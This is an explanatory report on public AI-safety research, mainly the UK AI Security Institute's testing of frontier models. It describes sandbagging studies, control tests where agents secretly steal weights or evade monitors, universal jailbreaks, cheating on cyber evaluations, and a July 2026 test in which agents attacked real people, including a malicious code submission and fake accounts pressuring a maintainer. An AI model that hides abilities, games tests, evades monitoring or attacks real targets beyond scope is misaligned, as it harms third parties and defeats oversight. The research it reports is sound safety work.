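# Public research on frontier AI models: how government programmes work and how their priorities and access differ from those of private developers

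## What studying a frontier model requires

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write text and code, answer questions in most fields of knowledge and carry out long tasks with software tools. A few private companies build them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Governments pay for research on these models because the abilities that make them useful could also help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and because the models sometimes behave in ways their makers did not intend. Unlike most publicly funded science, this research studies something a company owns, and the company largely decides how much of it a researcher may see.

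### Frontier models and their builders

"Frontier" is a relative term, and the models it covers change every few months, so lawmakers need a firmer definition. California's SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train, including later modifications, and it singles out developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Such a threshold is easy to state, but because it is fixed, a model above it stays above it long after better models have been released.

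Computing on that scale is mostly privately owned. The United States has 74.4% of the world's computing power, and almost 94% of that American capacity is private, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

Developers guard a model's weights most closely. These are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same for every user. To answer an input, the model combines it with the weights and computes a long series of intermediate values, called activations, which change with every input. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights on their own servers and sell use of the model. Anyone may download and examine the weights of an open-weight model. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that leading open-weight models matched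 closed models released four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks. Researchers can therefore have complete access to a model some months behind the frontier.

### Kinds of research

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and a capability evaluation tests what it can do. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour or more, while those of mid-2025 completed over 40%.

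Safeguard testing measures how hard it is to bypass the protections that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. AISI's testers needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for a system released six months later.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour, especially from its internal workings. For instance, AISI has tested whether small classifiers called probes can detect from a model's activations that it is underperforming on purpose.

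AI control means methods for keeping an AI system within limits that people set, though programmes define the term differently. In a December 2025 study, AISI attacked monitoring systems that look for sabotage by AI coding agents.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly when someone is trying to make it fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports that the rate at which the model resisted malicious instructions planted in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Robustness work overlaps with safeguard testing but often differs in scope. OpenAI tests adversarial prompts on the model without the filters it adds for customers, while an attack on the complete product must also get past those filters.

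### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals and allows some further training, and white-box access gives full access to the model. Most outside evaluations still use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The table divides these levels more finely, from the access any customer has to the access only the developer has.

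| Level | What the researcher gets | Depth, after Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The model as customers use it, with filters and usage limits | No access before release |
| Pre-release model | The same model before its launch | Black-box |
| Reduced safeguards | A version without some or all of the training and filters that block harmful requests | Black-box |
| Full written reasoning | The step-by-step text a model produces before its answer, known as the chain of thought | Black-box |
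| Fine-tuning | Permission to train the model further on chosen examples | Grey-box, or white-box if the researcher also sets the training objective |
| Activations and weights | The model's internal values, to read and at the deepest level to change | Grey-box to white-box |
| Checkpoints, training data, staff knowledge | Saved versions from different points in training, records of what went into the model, and the people who made it | Checkpoints are black-box; the rest counts as information about the model |

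Checkpoints belong in the last row, even though a tester only queries them, because they are part of the developer's record of how it made the model and only the developer can supply them.

Deeper access to a model carries security risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and that someone with access to activations might reconstruct parts of the design or even the weights. They think developers can manage most of these risks, for example by letting evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers.

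### Does the model hide an ability?

How much the depth of access matters depends on the question. It matters a good deal for finding out whether a model hides an ability when tested, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds, because a sandbagging model has the ability and suppresses it only in some contexts. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that the root difficulty is that sandbagging is a shortfall against the model's true ability, which the tester may not know.

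*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a contest to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger, which let the team prove that the models had the ability. The other three were not sandbagging, though two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

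A tester who has only the public product can say little about why a model scored low. The product's filters may have blocked the answer, and usage limits may keep the sample too small to be conclusive. If the model has a dangerous ability, customers already have access to it. Testing before release solves that last problem, but the tester still has the same kind of evidence, which can look innocent even when a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Cedar, one of the sandbagging models, had learned to imitate a much smaller model. Given a list of objects and asked how many were musical instruments, Cedar with its password counted five trombones separately and correctly answered 11. Without the password, it miscounted in the way a weak model might and answered 8. The smaller model answered 6.

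Developers frequently give CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, versions of their models with reduced safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI, which since 2026 has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of NIST, the standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. Testing these versions rules out refusal as the reason for a low score, but with this access alone evaluators cannot tell whether the model is unable to do the task or is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). When Taylor and colleagues tried training their models not to refuse, the models continued to sandbag.

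A model's written reasoning can settle whether it underperformed deliberately if it spells out a plan to do so. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its own past tests for such plans and had found none by December 2025, apart from cases where researchers had told a model to sandbag. This is reassuring only to the extent that models write down the reasoning that matters, and the evidence on that has become less encouraging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform when told to without being caught, even by monitors built to detect sandbagging. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, for reasoning of similar length. OpenAI asked for the behaviour in these tests, so the results are evidence of what the model can do, but not much evidence of how often it would do it unasked. Still,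 OpenAI accepts that a model's actions alone cannot conclusively separate deliberate underperformance from lack of ability, so sandbagging would be harder to identify without readable reasoning.

In Taylor and colleagues' strongest result, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. In the first phase of the contest, without any training, the second team had judged only one of the five models correctly and had named Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. With training, they recognised that Cedar was sandbagging but still judged only two of the five correctly. One reason was that they did not have time to train the other sandbagger on the hacking tasks where it underperformed. Another, which is harder to fix, was that training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a jump in performance does not prove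 that a model was hiding anything. This may not matter much for a safety decision, because a tester who has brought out a model's full ability knows what it can do, whatever the reason for its earlier score. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than ones a model suppresses of its own accord. The demonstrations in their contest also came from a stronger model. At the frontier, a stronger model may not exist, so human experts would have to write the demonstrations.

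A model's activations provide evidence that does not depend on what the model says. The second team's probes picked up signs of deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, but they also fired at an honest model that overused double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. More internal access does not always help. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to spot lies by four open-weight language models. Most of the benefit came from access to the internal layer nearest the output, and access to further layers sometimes made the probes worse at spotting kinds of lie absent from their training.

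The last level adds the model's history. With checkpoints, a researcher can look for tasks that an earlier version could do and a later one fails. OpenAI's finding that Astra's control over its written reasoning increased during training also required comparing versions. Training data shows whether the model was trained on the material an ability would require. In an earlier contest that Goyal and colleagues cite, which involved a hidden objective rather than a hidden ability, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only query the model did not. Staff can also tell outside researchers whether the company's own tests produced higher scores. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for giving independent evaluators access to staff, documents and internal systems similar to an employee's. When the non-profit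 evaluator METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, one person found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents in three weeks.

### Computing power, staff and secret knowledge

Even complete access is of little use to a researcher who cannot afford to run the tests. Standard evaluations cap the computing power an AI agent may use on a task, and AISI reported in 2026 that raising the cap changes the measured ability. A laboratory with little money can therefore underestimate a model's ability even when the model is not hiding it. Goyal and colleagues also found that resources can sometimes substitute for access. More queries and a larger analysis model helped more than access to the internals in estimating how differently a system treats two groups of people, but access mattered more for detecting manipulated answers and lies. Their fairness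 and manipulation experiments used small classifiers they had built themselves, so those results may not carry over to frontier models.

Studying a frontier model also takes time. Taylor and colleagues allowed 240 person-hours for five models, and the testers still ran out of time. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could see its reasoning on only two of those days. At the highest reasoning setting, about half the samples contained a statement that the model was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

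Studying a frontier model requires expert staff because automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes teams of cybersecurity and AI specialists who probe a model by hand to find out how much human help it needs to finish an attack. These teams also need to know which attacks are serious threats, and some of that knowledge is secret. AISI draws on the National Cyber Security Centre and other parts of the British security services, and CAISI's agreements with developers provide for testing in classified settings.

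### Arguments for and against public research

The simplest argument for a public role is that governments hold secret knowledge that companies cannot acquire by hiring. Egan and colleagues add that companies lack the commercial incentive to manage risks to the nation as a whole.

According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluators typically work on a frontier model because its developer has invited them or is paying them, and disputes over what they may publish have already begun. One argument for public laboratories is that they are more independent because they don't rely on developers as clients. That independence is mostly financial, since a public laboratory still needs the developer's permission wherever access is voluntary.

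A third argument concerns public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid. AISI has given away its testing software, Inspect, since 2024, and Taylor and colleagues released their five models from the sandbagging contest for others to study. A company that paid for such work would share the benefit with its rivals, so it has less reason to do it. How much of this work companies leave undone would have to be measured.

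Public testing has some value even when it repeats what developers and private evaluators already do, as critics can argue much of it does. OpenAI, AISI and Apollo all examined the alignment of GPT-6 Astra, meaning how far its behaviour matches what people intend. OpenAI reported that Astra respected boundaries better than its predecessor. AISI put the model in simulated hacking exercises whose rules did not mention internet access, and in 60 of 499 runs it attacked software suppliers outside the exercise. When the rules prohibited internet use more explicitly, that fell to 2 in 500. OpenAI published both sets of findings in the same document.

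Hiring is a more practical worry. Egan and colleagues describe a government "playing catch-up" while technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies. AISI hired faster than this suggests and had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, about six months after its founding. But one institute's early record is weak evidence of how well agencies with ordinary budgets and pay can hire.

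Concerns about political direction are harder to answer, because the government funds the research. CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect directives from the commerce secretary, and AISI says government priorities have helped reshape its programme. AISI also withholds some of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. Working with secret knowledge requires some secrecy, but that secrecy weakens the public-goods argument, since other researchers cannot use or check what AISI withholds.

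## A research laboratory inside government: the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) employs researchers inside a government ministry to test the most advanced AI models and look for ways to make them safer. In its 2025 research agenda, AISI described itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. It shares much of what it learns with officials, security agencies and developers, but publishes only part of it.

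### How AISI came about

The British government began building the team that became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the summer of 2023. Eleven weeks later, the team had four research partnerships and an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, according to the timeline on AISI's website. It became an institute in November 2023, the month Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By February 2024 it had started testing models before their release. That April it agreed to test models with its American counterpart, and by the end of the year the two had published joint evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI also opened an office in San Francisco, partly to make hiring easier.

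The AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it and announced a focus on risks such as cyberattacks, fraud and weapons, according to Startups Magazine's *UK's AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*. The programme narrowed less than the new name suggests, since AISI's research agenda three months later still covered emotional attachment to chatbots and the effects of AI on jobs.

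AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so its staff ultimately work for a minister. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) names two parts of the department as functionally independent, the Government Office for Science and the Regulatory Horizons Council, but not AISI. AISI's scientists therefore have less formal protection than staff in those two bodies if a minister dislikes their findings.

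In mid-2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI and also advised the prime minister on AI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The AI Security Institute says it designed itself like a start-up within government. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, roughly three times as many as in May 2024. Some came from industry laboratories, so they know how companies build models but may have former colleagues at the companies they test.

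### Budget and computers

AISI's budget for 2025/26 was £66m, though its website gives this as its funding per financial year. DSIT's spending plans (2025) set aside £60m for each of the next four years to "maintain current operations", a cut of about 9% before inflation. The four-year total of £240m is about 0.4% of the department's research budget for the period. DSIT warned that the figures were a guide and that it might move money between years.

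In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, then promised AISI an additional £120m for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). HM Treasury did not state what period the money would cover, although it specified three years for the £23m promised to another body, the AI Economics Institute. The Budget-day report by Koopman (2026), *Budget 2026*, and the summary by the industry association techUK also give no period, so the annual increase is uncertain. AISI's planned budget would rise from £60m to £100m a year if it spent the £120m evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, or triple for a single year if it spent everything in that year.

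The money came after several security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, which had increased pressure on governments to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Healey also gave £40m to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £100m to an AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200m in credits for using their models.

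AISI also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5bn, through the national AI Research Resource and a supercomputing programme. That figure is the value of the machines, not money AISI can spend. The computers are useful for running open-weight models and training experimental ones, but less useful for work with closed models.

### Choosing which risks to study

AISI published its research agenda in May 2025 and still described it as its most recent in mid-2026. Under the agenda, AISI gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and to those that the most advanced models particularly worsen. It also considers whether a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver the solution. These criteria favour subjects on which the state has special knowledge or duties but do not rule out subjects that companies also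 study.

They led AISI to six risk domains.

| Domain | Main concern | Examples of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Attacks on or through computer systems | Automated hacking tasks, expert probing, simulated networks |
| Dual-use science | Scientific skill that could also help someone do harm | AISI kept the details out of its agenda, but has published results in chemistry and biology |
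| Criminal misuse | Help with fraud and other crimes | Large sets of criminal requests, exercises with crime specialists |
| Autonomous systems | Models that escape human oversight or take harmful actions | Tests of self-replication, sabotage and deliberate underperformance |
| Societal resilience | Overreliance on AI, unstable markets, disruption to jobs | Data on how people use AI, interviews, field observation |
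| Human influence | Persuasion, deception and emotional dependence | Laboratory studies with people, surveys |

AISI often starts with a way things could go wrong and works back to something it can measure. For autonomous systems, it borrows methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as fault trees, which trace an accident back through the failures that would have to come before it. It then breaks a dangerous ability into smaller ones. For instance, to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, AISI built 50 tasks covering the separate skills involved. One task required a model to smuggle out weights while doing a legitimate job, without alerting another model monitoring it.

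Some of the measures are much simpler. For criminal misuse, AISI and other parts of government wrote requests for help with crimes, including one about embezzling from a company without its auditors noticing, and reworded them to make a larger set. A language model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. AISI acknowledged that these tests covered only single text requests and measured only whether the model complied. A model could therefore score highly even if its answers would have been of little use to a criminal.

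The work on human influence needs human subjects. In one study, people and chatbots play a game in which a detective chats with another player and tries to determine the gender of that player, who may have instructions to lie. Because a chatbot can take either part, AISI can measure both how well it deceives people and how well it identifies their gender when they may be lying.

Two further programmes serve all six domains. Capabilities Post-Training tries to get the best performance out of a model before AISI draws conclusions about it. Its researchers improve the prompts, add software tools and sometimes train the model further. Training a closed model further requires special permission from the developer. Science of Evaluations checks whether the measurements support the conclusions that AISI and others draw from them. It develops statistical methods for small samples and tries to predict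 a new model's abilities from the results of earlier models.

AISI hopes to have an effect in three ways. It informs the British government and its allies, especially the United States, to help them make better policy. It tries to turn findings into standards that companies and countries will adopt. It also acts as an independent technical partner to developers, testing their models and telling them about weaknesses. This last role depends on access to the models. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government.

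### Safeguards, control and alignment

AISI also works on solutions. Its safeguards team tries to break developers' safeguards, using automated methods and human experts. It tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters against misuse, and published AgentHarm, a set of tests for whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks. In those tests, leading models often complied with malicious requests even when nobody had tried to trick them. In February 2026 the team announced an automated attack that works against the best-defended systems. It produces universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's protections across many requests.

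The control team studies whether people could prevent a model from causing harm even if it had goals its makers did not intend. It concentrates on models that developers use inside their own companies, where an AI agent may be able to reach sensitive code and infrastructure. AISI built ControlArena, a set of test environments that imitate the systems of leading developers. In each one, an agent has an ordinary job and a hidden task, such as stealing the model's weights or sabotaging safety research, and AISI tests whether monitoring detects the hidden task. By July 2026, AISI was also attacking frontier companies' internal monitors.

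AISI organises this research by writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. One such argument, that an AI agent inside a company will not leak confidential data, depends on three claims: the testers brought out the model's full ability to steal data, the protections work at least as well in use as they did in the test, and the developer is cautious when predicting risk from the results. If a model can hide its ability from the testers, the first claim fails, and the whole argument fails with it.

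The alignment team works on systems that may become too capable to monitor. It aims first to make these systems honest, because an honest system could help with the rest of the research without sabotaging it. The team looks for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system will have some property if its training has converged (settled on a stable result). Experiments then have to show that real training converges.

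One method the team studies is debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges between them, in the hope that an honest debater can expose a false claim even when the judge could not have found the flaw alone. However, a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument so complicated that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to refute it. AISI is looking for versions of debate that avoid this problem, though they may require strict assumptions about how stable the arguments are. Even a successful proof would not address the human judge's systematic mistakes.

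AISI also funds outside researchers to do some of this work. In October 2024 it offered up to £200,000 each for projects on systemic AI safety, and by April 2025 it had announced 20 awards. A later £5m Challenge Fund offered grants of the same size for research on AI security, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The larger Alignment Project announced its first 60 projects in February 2026, when new partners brought its total funding to £27m, or £450,000 per project if the first group received all of it. AISI says it can mobilise more than £15m in grants, so the £27m should not be read as British government spending alone. Grants suit alignment theory well, since a mathematician working on debate does not need access to a closed model.

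### Model internals

The 2025 agenda has no interpretability programme, but it discusses model internals in several places as a means to other aims. The autonomous-systems team was testing probes to detect deception, and therefore sandbagging. It wanted to compare them with methods that use only a model's outputs, since it expected each approach to have advantages in different situations. The control team proposed using probes as monitors and using activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs.

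The alignment team defined a problem called "eliciting bad contexts", which is to find inputs that would make a model behave maliciously. Someone who could inspect the model's internals might find such inputs without waiting for them to turn up in testing. AISI saw this as a way to make interpretability useful without first explaining an entire neural network. The team also suggested that interpretability might help check whether a model had explored enough possible behaviours during training.

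AISI therefore treated model internals mainly as a source of warning signs. A probe can be useful for this even if nobody understands how the model produces the behaviour, though it is then hard to know when the probe will fail. AISI's interest grew after the agenda appeared. In July 2025 it published an introduction to its work on "white box control", and in May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, under the heading of Model Transparency.

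### A cyber evaluation from start to finish

AISI's cyber work best shows how it turns a concern into a measurement. The National Cyber Security Centre and other security specialists first help it identify ways AI could cause serious harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or a large increase in profitable cybercrime. For each scenario, AISI works out which abilities a model would need and estimates how much skill an attacker would need to get the model's help.

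AISI then builds tasks that test those abilities. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated evaluations, covering skills such as finding vulnerabilities, gathering intelligence and developing malware. Many cyber tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A computer can score them, so AISI can run them in the short time before a model's release. The hardest tasks require roughly professional-level skill.

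AISI also has experts probe models by hand, before and after release. It has since added cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must complete a series of steps. One of them, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. In spring 2026 AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations.

AISI then has to relate the scores to risk, and it develops frameworks for doing so. In 2025 it planned to compare its results with human performance and to test how much AI helps people with little hacking skill. Without such comparisons, a rising score is evidence that models are improving at the tasks, but it doesn't measure how much more damage attackers could do. AISI shares its findings with government partners and developers, and it has built sets of harmful and harmless cyber requests to help developers decide what their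 models should refuse.

More capable models have made these tests harder to run and interpret. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so success on a task does not always mean that a model has the skill the task was meant to measure. Agents may also learn where they are. An open-source agent called OpenClaw, which AISI had placed in an isolated test environment, identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite AISI's precautions. AISI also disclosed that later that July, agents in a single cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet.

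### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's main public account of its results is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests on more than 30 models. The tests included automated questions, longer written tasks, simulated environments and studies with people. AISI ran each task ten times per model unless otherwise noted. It did not compare named models or developers, and it withheld the details of its most dangerous tests.

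Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete cyber tasks typically requiring more than ten years of human experience. AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months or so.

AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for chemistry and biology and gave them to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. The best models overtook the biologists in 2024 and by 2025 exceeded their score by up to 60%. Models did less well at designing plasmids, small circles of DNA that genetic engineers use. They could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to complete a design.

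AISI came closer to measuring danger in a study that asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people who used a frontier model as for people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in ten people in the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about a third of the AI group did. The result concerns writing a protocol, which is easier than carrying one out. Graders scored the protocols on a ten-point scale, and AISI checked a selection of the AI-written ones in a real laboratory.

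AISI also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Models' success rate on its self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though at the time AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to.

The charts plot the best result so far, so the line never falls, even when a new model does worse than an older one. This is reasonable for tracking the most dangerous ability available, but it makes progress look smoother than it is. The report also does not name the models, so readers cannot use it to compare developers. By late November 2026 AISI had not listed a second edition among its publications, although it had released many separate studies, one of which cast doubt on the cyber figures.

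### What cheap tests miss

In July 2026 AISI published evidence that standard tests can seriously understate what models can do. Evaluators limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and the number used is a rough measure of how much computing the agent needs. These limits used to matter little. According to an earlier AISI study, older models tended to get stuck because they lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes, so with a higher limit they mostly used more tokens before failing.

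Newer models make better use of extra computing. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* measured how models' results changed as their token budgets rose from low to very high. An agent can use a larger budget to extend one attempt or to make several. For about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, models succeeded only with at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

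The researchers summarised ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The horizon at the frontier was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Both numbers come from curves fitted to the results, so they are less certain than a simple count of successes.

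The difference arises because a fixed token limit stops agents on the longest tasks first. Across 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task.

The token limit also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that cyber time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in the Trends Report. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens. An increase of that size would shorten the 4.7-month doubling time to around three months, although the two estimates cover different periods.

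More computing does not improve results on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing limit, probably because an agent gains most from extra computing when it can check its own work, for instance by running code. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

The right token budget for judging risk is not obvious. Few criminals would spend as much on a single attack as a government or a large criminal group could, so a low limit may be a fair guide to casual misuse. But the price of computing keeps falling, and many more attackers may soon be able to afford what only wealthy ones can this year. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to predict results at large budgets from smaller runs. It has also released software that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.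 A budget of 50 million tokens allows 20 times as much computing as one of 2.5 million, so thorough testing costs a public laboratory much more.

### How AISI is held to account

Ministers have the most direct power over AISI, since they set its budget and can change its priorities, as Kyle did in 2025. Parliament sees AISI's work mainly through DSIT. The department presents its annual report and accounts to the House of Commons, the National Audit Office audits the accounts, and Commons committees can question ministers and officials about them.

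The 2026 annual report gives limited information about AISI's performance. DSIT credits AISI with testing more than 30 models, publishing the Trends Report, securing access agreements with the major developers and growing to more than 100 technical staff. These mostly describe what AISI has done, and Parliament cannot tell from them whether anyone is safer as a result. DSIT places AISI under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator is the share of adults who report seeing potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the past four weeks. AISI's work on frontier models could be excellent or terrible without affecting this figure, which was 63% in spring 2022 and 66% in summer 2025.

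Other scientists provide a more relevant check on AISI's published research. AgentHarm appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and *Science* published an AISI study of AI persuasion in December 2025. The Science of Evaluations team is also supposed to challenge AISI's methods. The test-budget study suggests that the team does so, since the study undermined figures AISI had published months earlier.

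The industry association techUK says in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that it had asked the government to increase AISI's funding, and calls the institute "a genuine source of technical expertise and influence". This suggests that companies find AISI useful, or at least not a burden.

The most direct sign of success would be a developer making its model safer because of something AISI found. AISI says it tells developers about gaps in their safeguards and supports their safety decisions, but outsiders can't easily tell how much difference this makes. AISI's testers now need much longer to defeat safeguards against biological misuse. AISI's attacks may have contributed to this, but the developers had their own reasons to strengthen those safeguards and might have done so anyway.

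## One security test investigated by the institute and by the developer

In late July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing tried to attack real people and organisations over the internet. Most of the attempts came from Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. AISI and Anthropic both investigated and published their findings side by side on 23 October, giving outsiders a rare chance to compare what a public laboratory and a developer can each learn about the same behaviour.

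### What happened in July

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran an exercise 122 times with seven frontier models, as Shivam reported in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could find tools as a real attacker would, and switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure their full ability. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

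In the most serious case, Mythos 5 failed to get into the network and then turned to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It mistook the project for part of the exercise and tried a supply-chain attack, submitting malicious code to be included in software that other people install. It then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. A human reviewer rejected it. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI knows of no real-world harm.

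The agent's reasoning was hard to interpret. Early on it ruled out one method because it would cause real harm, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. It then went back and forth on whether it was in a simulation, and at one point it concluded that the consequences were real and carried on anyway. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that in August AISI still did not know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

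### Replaying the attack

AISI's researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer because it thought the maintainer was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested this by changing what the model knew. When an agent on a long task runs out of room for its history, its software replaces the history with a summary and the agent continues from there. The researchers stopped the July transcript just before the agent submitted the malicious code, generated such a summary and edited it.

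They first removed words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. They either let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. Another model simulated the results of the agent's actions, so nothing reached the internet. They did 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 runs per model.

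Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications before it answered, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. (AISI counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) An explicit order had much more effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is still a high rate for something plainly prohibited, but such an order would normally come from the user or the operator, and the model might have given more weight to one from them.

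Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But the size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

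AISI asked its questions separately from the runs in which the model resumed its task, so the model that attacked had usually not just been reminded of the harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many runs the model may not have considered the question, which is a different failure from knowing the answer and ignoring it. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* may therefore overstate the gap between the model's answers and its actions by describing the model as agreeing that an attack would be harmful and then going ahead.

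When Mythos 5 did address whether the maintainer was real, its reasoning was often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. 90% of answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, though many human programmers keep such a file. Another 12% cited the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Mythos 5 dates from June 2026. About a third of the answers argued circularly that the exercise must be solvable, so the route the agent had found must be the intended one.

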